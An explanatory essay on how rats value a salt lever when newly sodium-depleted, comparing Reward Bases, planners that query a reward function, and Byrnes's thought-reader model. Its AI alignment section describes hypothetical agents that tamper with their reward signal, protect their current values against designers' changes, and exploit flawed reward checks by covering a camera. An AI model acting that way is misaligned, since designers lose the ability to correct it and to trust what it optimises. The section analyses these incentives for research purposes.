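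Duriez and colleagues describe the values of actions as changing dynamically with the animal's internal state, but in their equations the value of an action changes only after the agent has taken it. In one of their simulations, an agent had learned not to drink lithium chloride once its sodium was restored. When it was short of sodium again and only lithium chloride was available, it still gave the drink the low value it had learned earlier. Unlike the salt-starved rats, which did not have to try the salt first, the agent found the drink rewarding only when it happened to try some as an exploratory choice. It later stopped drinking because the lithium did not restore its sodium.

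### One prediction for each kind of reward

The lever's value could change at once if the rat had stored how much salt the lever predicts, rather than how bad that salt was. This is the idea behind Reward Bases, the model that Millidge and colleagues propose. The animal learns a separate prediction for each type of reward, with a separate prediction error. For salt,

$$\delta_{\text{salt}} = r_{\text{salt}} + \gamma V_{\text{salt}}(s') - V_{\text{salt}}(s),$$

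where $r_{\text{salt}}$ is the amount of salt that arrives, whether the rat likes it or not. To evaluate a situation, the animal weights each prediction by its present need and adds up the results:

$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s).$$

With one unit of salt per trial and a learning rate of 0.2, the salt lever's salt prediction reaches 0.89 after ten trials. If the weight for salt is −1, the lever is worth −0.89. If depletion changes the weight to +1, the lever is immediately worth +0.89, without new learning. The sugar lever keeps its value because it doesn't predict salt, and a quinine lever would stay as bad as before for the same reason. The control lever predicts nothing, so it stays at 0. The model therefore finds the right cue, because the need acts on the prediction of salt and not on the levers.

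If the weights never change, the model gives exactly the same values as ordinary learning, so most experiments can't distinguish the two. It also doesn't need a world model. The rat only has to know how much salt to expect in total once the lever is out, not that a spray of salt comes next.

To simulate the lever experiment, Millidge and colleagues trained an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 on 100 trials, in which either the salt lever or the sugar lever appeared at random. During training, they set the weights to −1 for salt and 1 for sugar. They then converted values into amounts of approach behaviour using a straight line fitted only to the rats' behaviour in the normal state. For the depleted state, they changed the salt weight to 0.5, which they chose because it matched the data.

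The match is therefore weak evidence. A straight line has two adjustable constants, which is enough to fit the average approach to two levers in the normal state, and the new weight was then used to fit the salt lever after depletion. The only result left to predict was the sugar lever, which the model correctly predicts will hardly change. The simulation does show that changing one number is *enough* to reproduce the reversal, and that the ordinary learner has no number that could be changed to do this.

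The model's other support comes from studies of dopamine. If the brain keeps separate predictions for different rewards, some dopamine neurons should respond more to errors about one type of reward than another. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from one monkey that saw signals for different amounts of juice and banana. Of 19 neurons, 7 responded to value differently depending on which reward was coming. Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary. In another experiment, without salt, rats had eaten their fill of one reward but not of another. Their dopamine rose less when a lever for the first reward came out, even on the first trial, before they had received any of it from the lever. The model reproduces this too, though with two weights fitted to eight data points.

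### Where the weight comes from

To explain why the weight changes from −1 to 0.5, Millidge and colleagues suggest that it is proportional to the setpoint minus the body's current salt level, and that evolution may have hardwired this calculation into areas such as the hypothalamus. A rat could then value salt the first time it ran short of it.

This suggestion has a gap. A rat exactly at its setpoint would have a weight of 0, so it should be indifferent to the lever, not repelled by it. The simulated weight of −1 would mean that a healthy rat already has too much sodium. The missing piece is that a big dose of very salty water would take a balanced rat well past its setpoint, and van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, supply it. They assume that the body's condition gets worse with the square of its distance from the setpoint. If $m$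 is the present shortage and $r$ the size of the dose, the benefit of the dose is

$$U = mr - \frac{r^2}{2}.$$

The first term is the benefit of relieving the shortage, and the second is a penalty that grows with the square of the dose. For a dose of 2, the same equation gives −2 for a balanced rat and 6 − 2 = 4 for a rat that is 3 units short. Van Swieten and Bogacz propose that the brain stores $r$ in a basal ganglia pathway that promotes action and $r^2/2$ in one that suppresses it, and that dopamine adjusts the balance between them according to need.

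Their equation for evaluating a dose would explain the rats' behavior, but their learning rules would not. In the simplest version of those rules, the rat learns $r$ at a rate proportional to its present need. A rat that has never been short of salt has $m = 0$ throughout training, so its estimate of $r$ stays at 0 while its estimate of the penalty climbs to 2. When the injections raise $m$ to 3, the lever is worth $3 \times 0 - 2 = -2$, so the model predicts that the rat will keep running away. The simulated animals learned both quantities when their need varied from trial to trial, but the real rats supposedly never had that experience.

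Van Swieten and Bogacz made learning depend on need because of a result from Cone and colleagues, who trained some rats on a cue for salt while they had plenty of sodium, then tested them after sodium depletion. Dopamine rose when the salt arrived but not when the cue appeared, as though the rats had learned nothing about the cue. This is hard to reconcile with the lever experiment, in which the rats clearly learned about the salt while they had plenty of sodium.

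In the version of Reward Bases that simulated the lever experiment, the speed of learning depends on the square of the weight. Strong dislike therefore produces learning just as strong need does, and only indifference prevents it. This may be why the rats learned about the lever, since the salt was so unpleasant. But strong dislike doesn't seem to be necessary, because the rats in the 2017 compartment experiment drank their salt voluntarily during training and still looked for it when depleted. The basic version of Reward Bases, in which learning doesn't depend on need, fits these behavioural results better but Cone's dopamine results worse.

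A behavioural experiment could also distinguish the models without brain recordings. An experimenter could train rats with three levers, for weak, medium and strong salt, then deplete the rats of salt and see which lever they prefer. The additive version of Zhang's model predicts that they will prefer the lever for weak salt. Reward Bases predicts that they will prefer strong salt, because a weight that changes sign reverses the order of preference, just as a negative $\kappa$ would. In van Swieten and Bogacz's equation, the best dose is the one that exactly makes up the shortage, so the preferred lever should depend on how depleted the rats are.

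### Were the rats really new to salt hunger?

All of this assumes that the rats had never been short of salt, which nobody had checked. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes suggests that the rats might have had mild shortages before, and learned from eating slightly salty food that salty things are good when they are short of salt. They could then have applied this to a much saltier solution and a much worse shortage. He doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but he thinks it is worth checking.

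The thirst experiment provides a precedent. Dickinson and Balleine originally found that rats needed practice at drinking sugar water while thirsty, but when Shipley and Colwill used more dilute sugar water, thirsty rats didn't need that practice. Dickinson and Balleine found the same, and suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had been drinking when thirsty all their lives. An experimenter who hadn't thought of this could easily have concluded that the rats' knowledge was innate.

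Whether a little experience with salt could have the same effect depends on how a rat generalises. Let $s$ be the strength of the salt it expects and $n$ how short of salt it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Lever training teaches it that $s = 1$ and $n = 0$ is worth −1. Suppose it also remembers a meal worth 0.02, which was slightly salty ($s = 0.1$) and eaten during a slight shortage ($n = 0.2$). If the rat learns a rule for value of the form $V = as + bsn$, it will arrive at $a = -1$ and $b = 6$. Strong salt in a severe shortage ($s = n = 1$) is then worth 5, so remembering that one meal is enough to make the lever's value positive.

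A rat that adds the two influences, with $V = as + cn$, would learn $a = -1$ and $c = 0.6$ from the same two experiences. When it is severely depleted, the salt lever is worth −0.4 and the control lever 0.6, so it should avoid the salt lever and approach the control lever. The real rats did the opposite. The generalisation account works only if rats tend to multiply expected salt by need, which is already much of what Reward Bases assumes. Rats may have learned to do this from food and hunger, or water and thirst, but then the account depends on much more experience than a few salty meals.

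The salt appetite of unweaned pups is some evidence against the account, since they had little chance to learn what salt is good for. But the pups could taste the salt, so this is evidence that the evaluation of the *taste* is innate. Adult rats might still need experience before they act on a cue.

A rearing experiment would test whether the rats were generalising from past rewards, though Byrnes doesn't describe a test. One group of rats would grow up without ever tasting salt while short of it. The experimenters would feed them unsalted food, deliver ample sodium through a stomach tube or an implanted pump, and check their aldosterone regularly for signs of a shortage. They would have to begin with the mothers, since milk contains sodium. A second group would go through several mild shortages with slightly salty food available. Both groups would then have the same lever training with 9%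 salt, the same injections, and the same test with no salt. Only the second group should rush to the lever if the original rats were generalising, but both groups should if the evaluation is innate.

A third group would strengthen the test. These rats would have the same mild shortages, but the experimenters would relieve each shortage through the stomach tube while the rats tasted almond. If rats learn from experience what is good in a shortage, these rats should later chase a cue for almond and have no particular interest in a cue for salt.

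### What an explanation needs

Whatever the result of that experiment, the rat would need to predict salt specifically. If it had stored only that the lever is bad, even a well-learned rule about salty things would not help it. Unless the results favoured generalisation, the rat would also need to be able to evaluate the predicted salt in its present bodily state without having learned to do so from rewards in that state.

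One alternative to Reward Bases, the *successor representation*, shows that a good prediction isn't enough by itself. It stores, for each situation, how much time the animal can expect to spend in every other situation, giving less weight to the distant future. Multiplying each of these numbers by the reward in the corresponding situation and adding up the results gives the learned value. The successor representation takes more memory than Reward Bases (1,296 numbers against 108 in a small grid world that Millidge and colleagues tested), but it can adapt at once to any new set of rewards. A depleted rat could use it to work out that the lever leads to the spray of salt. But the rat would still need some other way to know that the spray is now good, because it hasn't tasted any.

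Reward Bases has both ingredients, and in this model reward doesn't depend on thought. Salt counts toward $r_{\text{salt}}$ only when it arrives, and need changes the weight on a learned prediction. A rat that learned this way would run to the lever on its first appearance without having received a reward for thinking of salt. The model doesn't specify whether the learned prediction would also respond to salt the rat merely imagined.

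## Could a planner put imagined states to the true reward function?

In Reward Bases, a salt-depleted rat runs to the lever because its need changes the weight on a stored prediction. A rat that plans could instead imagine the salt and find out how good it would be now. To do this, its planner would need a reward-query channel, which would let it evaluate the imagined salt with the true reward function.

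### Three kinds of access

An agent with the least access sees only the reward signal as it arrives. Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns an Atari game without ever seeing the source code that computes its score. A rat in this position would keep running from the lever until it had tasted the salt again.

An agent can also build its own copy of the reward function from the rewards it has seen. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, starts without the rules of its games, learns to predict rewards, and uses those predictions when it plans. Such a copy predicts a reward for any state the agent can imagine, but its predictions for unfamiliar states are guesses.

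Suppose the rat's copy takes two inputs, the expected taste and the need for salt, and has been trained only at a need of 0, where salt is worth −1. If the copy ignores need, it still returns −1 and the rat flees. If it assigns 0 to every new combination, the rat is indifferent. It might instead return a wide range of possible values, which would give the rat a reason to approach warily and try a little. But the real rats went straight to the lever and gnawed it, which fits none of these cases. The copy could return the right value if it had been trained during earlier shortages on how need changes the value of a taste, but that is the generalisation account again.

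A planner with a reward-query channel can look up an imagined state's reward instead of predicting it. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, for example, plays chess and Go with rules that DeepMind built in. When its search reaches an imagined checkmate, those rules determine who has won, even if the program has never encountered that position.

Engineers get the same benefit from *model-predictive control*. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, describes a version in which the planner generates random sequences of actions and runs each one through its model. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total reward, and plans again. The engineer usually writes the reward function, which might penalise a drone for its distance from a target and for the power it uses. If the engineer moves the target, the drone changes course the next time it plans, without new learning.

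A rat with this kind of access imagines salt, submits it to the reward function along with its current bodily state, and gets back +1. The function has never returned +1 for salt before, but it always would have for a salt-depleted rat. The rat can therefore run to the lever the first time it appears.

Neuroscientists often call the rats' behaviour model-based, a label that doesn't specify which kind of access the rats have. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, for example, describes model-based evaluation as combining predicted outcomes with "separately learned" information about their current worth. This information is a learned copy of the reward function, so it would not help a rat that has never enjoyed salt.

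### Gleave's challenge to Byrnes

In his 2020 post, Byrnes doubted that any standard machine learning algorithm could do what the rats did. Gleave replied in the comments that model-based methods would probably manage a toy version of the task. In his version, the agent may or may not be salt-deprived, salt water may or may not be present, and the agent can press a lever or do nothing. The agent learns that pressing brings salt water. The planner rates that outcome as bad while the agent has enough salt but good once the agent is deprived, so the agent then presses the lever.

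Byrnes objected to the last step, arguing that the planner had never seen a reward in the deprived state and so had no basis for concluding that salt would now be good. Gleave agreed that a planner without access to the reward function would fail, but said that most model-based methods he had seen assume they can evaluate the reward function in any state. He thought this was the key to how the rats solved the problem.

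Byrnes then looked for examples. AlphaZero had access to the true reward function, but MuZero did not. When he searched for model-based learning on Atari games, the first result was another method that learned its rewards from observation. Gleave recognised the method and agreed that it couldn't adapt without new experience. Byrnes took Gleave's word about what was typical in the field and narrowed his claim to say the rats' behaviour ruled out only agents that learn about the reward function by observing past rewards. Gleave accepted the new wording.

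By the end, they agreed that a query channel would be enough, but they had not settled whether brains contain one. The number of algorithms that assume such access is little evidence either way, because an engineer can give a planner access to the reward function with one line of code, whereas a brain needs neurons that carry the query and the answer.

Gleave's toy task also differs from the real experiment, where pressing the lever had no effect. Byrnes first described this incorrectly, and Berridge corrected him. If salt follows the lever whatever the rat does, a planner with an accurate world model gives the same value to pressing, grooming and sitting still. The query explains why the rats would come to value the lever's appearance, but not why they gnawed it.

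Thought-dependent reward doesn't explain the gnawing by itself either. In a later comment, Byrnes suggested that when the brainstem expects something very good at any moment, it makes the rat act vigorously on whatever the rat is thinking about. Outside a laboratory, the rat is usually thinking about whatever is about to bring the good thing. In the experiment, the rat is looking at a lever, so it goes over and nibbles it. Byrnes advised against thinking too hard about the details.

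Gleave mentioned a limit of some planners that also matters for animals. Many programs save time by mostly simulating actions that past training favours. If a rat's training has left it with a one-in-a-thousand chance of imagining an approach to salt, then a hundred imagined sequences have only about a 10% chance of including one. The planner could evaluate salt correctly but would rarely imagine approaching it. Programs usually add some deliberate exploration to reduce this problem. The rats with the lever wouldn't have faced it, since every future they could imagine after the lever came out contained salt.

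### The theory from Dayan and Berridge

*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014), published soon after the lever experiment, presents a theory that relies on much the same access. Most computational models had treated Pavlovian predictions as model-free. Dayan and Berridge argue, as Robinson and Berridge had, that the lever evoked the outcome's saltiness rather than its past value.

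Their formula adds up the rewards of everything the model predicts, evaluated for the body as it is now. If $b'$ is the new bodily state and $T(s,s')$ the learned probability that situation $s'$ follows $s$, then

$$V(s,b') = r(s,b') + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,s')\, r(s',b') + \dots,$$

where the dots stand for situations further in the future. For the salt lever, the sum is short. The lever itself gives no reward, salt follows with a probability of 1, and salt is worth +1 to a depleted rat. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the lever is worth 0.9. In the normal state, the same learned $T$ gives −0.9.

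The rat can learn $T$ from its fifty or more pairings of lever and salt, but it has no experience from which to learn $r(s',b')$, the reward for salt in a depleted body. Dayan and Berridge describe planning as searching a tree of possible futures whose leaves are remembered values. Before the test, the only leaves for intense saltiness were nasty, and a new one "would be required somehow to bud." Their formula gives the right values if some part of the brain can supply the new reward value without first learning it, but that ability is what most needs explaining in the rats' behaviour.

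They write that nobody has yet proposed a full algorithm for the computation, and that they hope the paper will prompt someone to do so. Byrnes thought the paper offered no real answers, just literature and some interesting but vaguer ideas. That seems a little harsh, since the paper divides the problem into a prediction that the rat learns and an evaluation that it apparently doesn't have to learn. But the formula would be the same whether the evaluation went to a planner as information or to the rat as a reward signal, so the theory can't distinguish between the query channel and thought-dependent reward.

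Dayan and Berridge also suggest that the evaluation might happen in older parts of the brain, where evolution may have built the ability. They cite an experiment by Wirsig and Grill in which rats without a neocortex still revalued things they had learned when they developed a new appetite for salt, and conclude that the cortex isn't necessary for this. Byrnes read parts of the write-up and reported that the experiment hadn't tested whether rats would go for salt from memory alone. He strongly expects that rats without a neocortex would fail the lever test.

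Someone could run that test. If the rats failed, it would suggest that the cortex supplies the prediction of salt, as both Byrnes's proposal and a cortical planner with a query channel require. If they passed, a simple link between lever and taste in the older parts of the brain might explain the result without a planner.

### Is the brain's reward function too big to query?

Byrnes gives three reasons for doubting that the brain has a query channel. One is the size of the calculation. Real reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, on hormones, and on several brain regions whose calculations he believes involve millions of neurons. An animal can learn to predict this system's output by observing it, but running the system, or a duplicate, on imagined events seems unrealistic to him.

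For the whole reward function, he is probably right. A rat can't work out how much a burn would hurt by sending an imagined flame to the pain receptors in its paw. But salt requires much less. The hormones of sodium depletion are already in a depleted rat's blood, so its brain doesn't have to simulate them. Only the taste is missing. The channel could carry a short list of predicted tastes $\hat{t}_i$ to a circuit that knows the present worth $n_i$ of each, and the circuit could return

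$$q = \sum_i n_i \hat{t}_i.$$

Suppose the rat expects one unit of saltiness and 0.2 units of bitterness, and bitterness is always worth −1 per unit. In the normal state, saltiness is also worth −1 per unit, so the reward function returns −1.2. After depletion, saltiness is worth +1 per unit, so the function returns 0.8.

Byrnes seems to accept this part. In the same discussion, the commenter JenniferRM proposed that an innate circuit scores each food by matching its nutrients against the body's shortages. Byrnes agreed that the brainstem or hypothalamus can evaluate a profile of flavours and smells in light of the body's needs, and said this component seemed "quite straightforward". He was more interested in how the learned world model connects to such a circuit.

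The sum for $q$ has the same form as the weighted sum in Reward Bases, but the need multiplies the salt in one imagined outcome instead of a stored total of the salt that usually follows a cue. A planner could therefore evaluate a drink it had only just thought of making from familiar parts.

A narrow channel would be useless for some questions, which makes it easier to test. It would respond directly to the body's need, so a rat with plenty of sodium could not use it to judge how good salt will be tomorrow, after an injection. Nor would it help with outcomes that are bad for reasons other than taste. Dayan and Berridge suggest that a change in bodily state may alter a cue's attraction more readily than a learned aversion does, such as an aversion to a food that once made the animal ill. They think this may be because bodily states act more directly on the circuits that revalue the cue. A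 narrow channel would have this property, but so would Reward Bases.

Planning can take a lot of computation even when each query to the reward function takes little. Daw and Dayan (2014), in *The algorithmic anatomy of model-based evaluation*, say that reasoning with a model presents severe computational challenges. An animal that looks ten steps ahead, with three options at each step, has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences to consider and may need to evaluate an outcome for each. The lever experiment required very little planning, because the salt came right after the lever.

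### How could the brain ask?

Byrnes next asks how the planner would submit its query, since the brain would need some way to get an imagined taste to the evaluating circuit. But his own proposal also requires innate circuits to receive a signal when the animal has salt in mind. Both proposals need the same connection, so this can't be a reason to prefer thought-dependent reward. The next section discusses how the brain could produce that signal.

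Dayan and Berridge discuss a simple way to make the connection, which goes back to Pavlov. In *stimulus substitution*, a cue activates some of the brain regions that normally respond to the outcome. If the lever partly activates the regions that respond to salt on the tongue, the circuits that evaluate real salt could also evaluate the expected salt, without elaborate planning. As one would expect from such a mechanism, the rats made licking movements at a lever that had given them no salt.

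The substitution can't be complete, though, since animals don't mistake the cue for the outcome. Dayan and Berridge give the example of a hungry rat that has learned that another rat's arrival means food is coming. It approaches and grooms the other rat but doesn't try to eat it.

The evaluating circuit also has to send its evaluation back to the planner. If it uses the ordinary reward signal, imagining salt is itself rewarding, which is thought-dependent reward. A query channel therefore needs a different signal for this.

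### A reply that is not a reward

The commenter ADifferentAnonymous proposed such a reply, based on the experience of choosing dinner. The commenter imagines various foods, notices which seems most appetising, and orders it. Imagining a food seems to produce a signal about how rewarding it would be to eat, but the signal doesn't feel like a reward. If it did, one might expect people to enjoy fantasising about the food they had just ordered, which this commenter generally has no desire to do.

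The commenter ADifferentAnonymous called the signal "hypothetical reward". The cortex would send imagined sensations to the older parts of the brain and receive an estimate of the reward they would bring. The brain would need this signal in addition to the ordinary reward signal, and ADifferentAnonymous asked whether there was any reason to think it didn't have one.

In terms of the equations, the two proposals put the result of the evaluation in different places. Suppose that before the lever appears the rat's learned value is 0. When the lever comes out, the rat imagines the salt. With a separate reply, the reward signal stays at 0 and the planner receives $q = 1$. It then gives the lever a value of 0.9, because the salt is one step away. If that value enters the reward prediction error, the result is

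$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 - 0 = 0.81.$$

The error is positive even though the rat has received no reward. With thought-dependent reward, the error would be positive because $r$ itself was positive. A burst of dopamine when the lever appears would fit either account.

Byrnes made a similar point in his reply. He allowed that there could be a signal meaning that eating whatever the animal has in mind would be rewarding. But the cortex would turn that signal into a prediction of reward, which would produce a positive prediction error, so he asked why the brain wouldn't just send a reward directly. That would be simpler, but a separate signal lets the animal learn that a food would be good while knowing that it has none, without rewarding it for imagining the food again. As ADifferentAnonymous observed, imagining how good beans would be is no harder when there are none in the house.

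The commenter also suggested that the reply might be a bodily feeling. A thought of salt might make a salt-depleted rat salivate and feel something in its stomach. If the rat had learned from ordinary meals that this feeling precedes good food, it would conclude that salt was worth having. It would need an innate reaction to imagined salt, but no past experience of a salt shortage. An experimenter could test this by blocking the nerves that carry signals from the stomach and checking whether depleted rats still rush to the lever. If they did, there could still be a separate reply, since the signal could stay within the brain.

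This introspective evidence is weak. People may not notice small rewards, and thinking about food they have already ordered may be dull because they no longer learn anything new from it. ADifferentAnonymous later decided that a second signal might not be necessary, because a reward that follows changes in expectation could carry the same information.

### Learned values and queries together

Byrnes's remaining objection is that there seems to be good evidence that the brain makes choices using learned values and updates those values with prediction errors. He couldn't immediately see how it could also make choices by querying the true reward function.

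AlphaZero shows how a planner could do this, since it uses the rules of the game to score the finished games it reaches in its search. Most positions in the search are unfinished games, which the rules don't score, so for those it relies on a learned estimate of who is likely to win. Dayan and Berridge point out that planning in chess commonly replaces the distant future with such an estimate. They interpret Zhang's formula similarly, as a fresh evaluation of the reward linked to the cue plus a stored value for everything after that. A rat could apply its reward function to the salt it expects in a few seconds and use learned values for the rest of the day.

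There is also evidence that the brain mixes the two. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), Robke, Arbab and colleagues trained rats on a cue for food and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core. After the rats had eaten enough to make the food less valuable, the cue produced less dopamine even before it was paired with the food again. A value that changes only through new experience with the cue would not have fallen so quickly. But rats have experience of eating when full, so a learned copy of the reward function could explain the drop without a query to the true one.

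*Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar, 2022) found that planning also affects simpler learned values in people. Participants made choices in a two-stage task and rated an irrelevant feature they had seen when making a decision. Rewards changed the ratings, but the change depended on whether, in hindsight, the participant should have chosen that action. A learner that simply credited whatever came before a reward wouldn't make this correction.

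Neither experiment tested a need that the subjects had never experienced, so neither shows that brains can query the true reward function. But both make Byrnes's last objection look weak, because if planning can change dopamine signals and learned values, a query could reach the same systems through the planner. The size objection is still strong against a channel for the whole reward function, but it doesn't rule out a narrow one that handles tastes and needs.

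### Why the distinction matters for AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, became interested in this kind of access for another reason. An agent that tries to maximise its future reward signal may discover that it can interfere with the signal. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed *observation-utility agents*, which score the futures they predict with their own utility function instead of predicting the reward signal they will receive. Tom Everitt and colleagues later analysed *current-reward-function agents*, which imagine possible futures and score them with the reward function they have now.

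Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 10 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one. It could also rewire itself so that its reward signal reads 100 whatever the room is like. A robot that predicts its future reward signal prefers 100 to 10, so it rewires itself. A robot that scores the same imagined future with its current reward function gives it 0 because the room is still dirty, so it cleans the room instead.

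This gives the robot less reason to tamper with its reward signal, but it can create a reason to protect its present reward function. If someone plans to change what the robot values, the present function will give a low score to the future in which the changed robot leaves the room dirty. Everitt and colleagues showed that whether the agent has this reason depends on whether it considers future changes to its reward function when it plans.

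Animals would get only part of the protection. According to Dayan and Berridge, they readily learn actions that activate their dopamine neurons. A rat that chose only by querying its reward function about tastes would see no value in a lever that delivered neither food nor drink. But a rat that also uses learned values can still learn to seek the dopamine signal for its own sake, because once it has pressed the lever by accident, the artificial burst of dopamine can raise the lever's learned value.

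The query is also only as reliable as the reward function itself. If the robot's reward function measures dirt through a camera, an imagined future with a bag over the camera scores 10. That score is wrong even though the robot hasn't tampered with its reward function. More search makes this worse. If one in a thousand imagined plans gets a mistakenly excellent score, a planner that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, and one that considers a thousand has a 63% chance. The planner chooses the plan with the highest score, so if it finds a mistakenly excellent one, it will usually choose it.

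A narrow channel in a rat would make this kind of mistake. It would score imagined lithium chloride as highly as imagined salt because the two seem to taste alike, even though lithium chloride is useless in a sodium shortage. A rat comes across few drinks in its life, and hardly any contain lithium, but a planner that could search every possible substance for the best predicted taste would be much more likely to find one that tastes right and doesn't help.

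## Could the reward system read what the animal is thinking?

Thought-dependent reward and a reward-query channel both need a signal that the rat is thinking of salt. When the salt lever comes out, the rat's mouth is empty, so that signal can only come from what the rat has learned.

Byrnes uses a mouse's escape from birds to show what the genome can arrange without learning, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026). A dark shape that grows in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird, so the mouse runs. The genome can connect a detector for such shapes directly to a circuit for running away, because both are innate. Byrnes argues that this detector can't be in the visual cortex, which in his view learns its patterns during the animal's life. Some cortical neurons may come to represent growing dark shapes, but the genome can't specify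 in advance which ones. The detector can instead be in the superior colliculus, a separate visual system in the brainstem.

The genome can't specify which neurons will represent a salt lever either, and rats have no innate lever detector. The same problem arises in people with a bottle of soy sauce, and with much more abstract things. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist you admire, even though no innate circuit could contain the concept of a scientist. The essay treats this as a version of the *symbol grounding problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how abstract symbols connect to the things they stand for.

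### Tapping the cortex's prediction of taste

Byrnes's 2020 post describes three possible sources for the salt signal, which he thought of over about a year. The earliest relies on a theory that the cortex constantly predicts its own inputs and learns from its mistakes. If the theory is right, the cortex must contain a prediction of the taste of salt. The genome could run the taste nerve to a fixed spot in the cortex and take an output from a neuron at the same spot. This output would resemble the taste signal but arrive slightly earlier, with errors whenever the rat was surprised. Byrnes assumed that imagining salt activates the same parts of the world model as expecting it, so the output would also respond to imagined salt.

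He had mixed feelings about this idea. He had found no independent evidence for such an output, and what he had learned about the cortex's wiring made him doubt its outputs carry this kind of information. He kept considering the idea because he thinks that if a brain could do a calculation in ten workable ways, it probably uses all ten. That argument could be used to defend almost any proposal, and by 2022 he was more firmly against this one.

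### Paying the cortex to report salt

The cortex might also learn to signal salt because it gets a reward for doing so. Suppose it has a spare output line, which Byrnes calls S. An innate circuit receives its own copy of the taste signal, so it can reward the cortex whenever S is active while salt is on the tongue. At first the rat activates S by accident while eating something salty. The reward makes this a habit. When the rat later imagines salt, it uses the same part of its world model, so it activates S again.

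This would take a while to learn, but the much bigger problem Byrnes saw was that the cortex could learn to activate S whenever the body lacks salt, because the innate rule gives a reward whenever both conditions hold. If the reward is 1, a salt-depleted rat that keeps S active all day gets 1 at every moment, whatever it is thinking about. S would then indicate only that the rat needs salt, which its hormones already indicate. The rat would find the control lever as attractive as the salt lever, but the real rats ignored the control lever.

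A penalty for false reports wouldn't easily fix this. With a penalty of 0.4, a false report still earns a net reward of 0.6. A penalty of 1.5 makes the net reward negative, but it also punishes the rat for activating S when the salt lever comes out, because the salt hasn't reached its tongue yet. The innate circuit needs this kind of early signal.

### Training a thought reader

In Byrnes's favourite proposal, a separate predictor that never receives the reward does the reporting. This *thought reader* takes the world model's activity as input and learns to predict a real signal, here the taste of salt. Byrnes describes the procedure in words, but its simplest version is easy to write formally.

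The inputs are the activities $m_1, m_2, \dots$ of a more or less random sample of neurons in the world model. The reader multiplies each activity by a connection strength $w_i$, which starts at 0, and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i m_i.$$

This output is its prediction of salt. The training target $y$ comes from the tongue a moment later, and is 1 if there is salt and 0 if there isn't. The reader then changes each connection strength in proportion to its error and to that neuron's activity,

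$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,m_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Finally, an innate rule multiplies the output by the body's need for sodium, $n$, to produce a reward:

$$r = n\,\hat{y}.$$

Suppose two of the sampled neurons are active whenever the salt lever is out, each with an activity of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first trial the reader predicts 0 and salt arrives, so both connection strengths rise to 0.1. The next two predictions are 0.2 and 0.36. The prediction reaches 0.89 after ten trials and almost exactly 1 after fifty. Neurons that represent only the control lever keep a connection strength of 0, because no salt follows that lever.

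The two neurons acquire their connection strengths because they were active just before salt arrived. Any other pair active then would have worked as well, so nobody has to label the neurons in advance. The genome only has to specify where the reader gets its inputs, which nerve trains it and where its output goes. A healthy rat that hates the taste of salt trains its reader just as well as a depleted one, so the salt lever produces a reward the first time it appears after injections raise $n$ from 0 to 1. The reader's output is much like the salt prediction in Reward Bases, but here an innate rule turns it into a reward signal.

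The simple version has trouble with the timing of the real experiment, in which the lever was out for eight seconds before the salt arrived. If the same neurons were active throughout, with a target of 0 for seven seconds and 1 for the eighth, the reader would settle on a prediction of about one-eighth. Byrnes's later account avoids this by correcting the reader only when something happens, such as salt arriving or failing to arrive for a long time. Otherwise the reader's own output serves as its target, so there is no error and the reader doesn't change. He suggests that the rats responded within a few seconds because what is in a rat's head when the lever first comes out is similar to what is there eight seconds later.

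Salivation seems to be trained separately from deliberate thought and action. In a 2022 comment on his post, Byrnes points out that he can't salivate just by deciding to. Vividly imagining a salty cracker works a little, and fetching a real cracker works better. He explains this with two learning systems, one that controls deliberate thought and action and another that controls salivation. Whenever a thought triggers salivation but no salt follows, the salivation system learns to respond less to that thought.

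This made Byrnes less sure of his objection to the rewarded report. A cortex that benefits from false signals could also learn to produce thoughts that fool the reader, and he allows that it might still benefit after the reader has adapted. He now thinks the two proposals are more alike than they seemed, though he still prefers the separate reader. That preference seems justified, because rewarding false reports directly strengthens the habit of making them, while a reader's connections change only when it gets the taste wrong.

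### Many bodily predictions and one general one

Byrnes replaced the deprecated 2020 post with *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, which keeps the thought reader but changes much of the theory around it. He now divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem makes up over 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. In his view, its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are mostly innate.

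He compares the steering subsystem's rules to tax software that attaches a particular form if a company has an office in Texas. One such rule is that things are going well if the rat's body lacks salt and it is about to taste some. Taste signals go to both subsystems. One copy reaches the cortex, where it helps build the world model, and another reaches a nucleus in the medulla, at the base of the brain. The steering subsystem needs the real taste signal from this second copy to train the reader.

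Byrnes's model has hundreds of readers, which he calls *thought assessors*. Each predicts a particular bodily event, such as tasting salt, salivating or getting goosebumps. A much larger predictor estimates how well things are going in general, so it is close to a learned value. Byrnes places both kinds in the extended striatum, a group of regions that includes the nucleus accumbens and part of the amygdala. He guesses that in rodents the general predictor takes up about 20% of the extended striatum, and each bodily predictor a tiny fraction of one per cent.

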